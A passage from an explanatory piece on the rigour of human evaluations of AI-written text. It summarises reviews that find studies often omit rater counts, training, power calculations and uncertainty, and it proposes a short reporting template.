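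The biggest difference from a taste test is that an answer can be wrong however much people like it. For claims about what consumers perceive, such as "more chocolate flavour", ASTM accepts a trained panel in place of consumers only if its measurements predict what consumers notice. An accuracy audit, by contrast, needs experts because they catch false statements that users miss. Similarly, when a claim concerns something people can't taste, food companies send it to a laboratory.

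### What published studies report

Recent reviews suggest that few studies of language AI document their human judgements this thoroughly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 conference papers in which people judged longer pieces of AI-written text. They looked for 20 details, such as the instructions, the number of raters and how the researchers recruited them, and thought most studies should report about 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven. Only 9 per cent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, 6 per cent described filtering out poor data, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

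Among papers that gave the figures, the median study had 170 samples and three raters. With 170 independent votes, a head-to-head comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 61 to 39 split, but it would often miss a smaller one. Having only three raters is a tighter limit, because if their votes are correlated as in the invented study, they give no more information than 30 independent ones, however many they cast. These calculations apply directly only to the 22 per cent of papers that used pairwise comparisons.

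Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers gave the number of items in 86 per cent of tasks, but described raters' training in only 19 per cent and made the guidelines available in 34 per cent. The researchers caution that some teams may have trained their raters without mentioning it. Studies that evaluated models reported less than those that built datasets. Reporting improved over the period, but the researchers found no clear jump after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

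Automated tests have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16 per cent of the AI benchmarks it reviewed used any statistical test. Its checklist for researchers includes justifying the sample size, reporting uncertainty and describing any human raters.

Some studies plan this carefully. For *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), researchers calculated that at least five raters should each complete 84 evaluations of AI-written medical summaries. Before the main study, they trained the doctors on worked examples and checked that the doctors' ratings agreed. HUMAINE and Arena also document their methods far better than the median paper.

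Much of the missing information would take little space to report. Mei and colleagues summarise their own annotation study in one paragraph and offer it as a minimum template. A similar paragraph for a chatbot comparison should also give the exact model versions and settings, the source of the prompts, the dates, the question raters answered and the number of ties.
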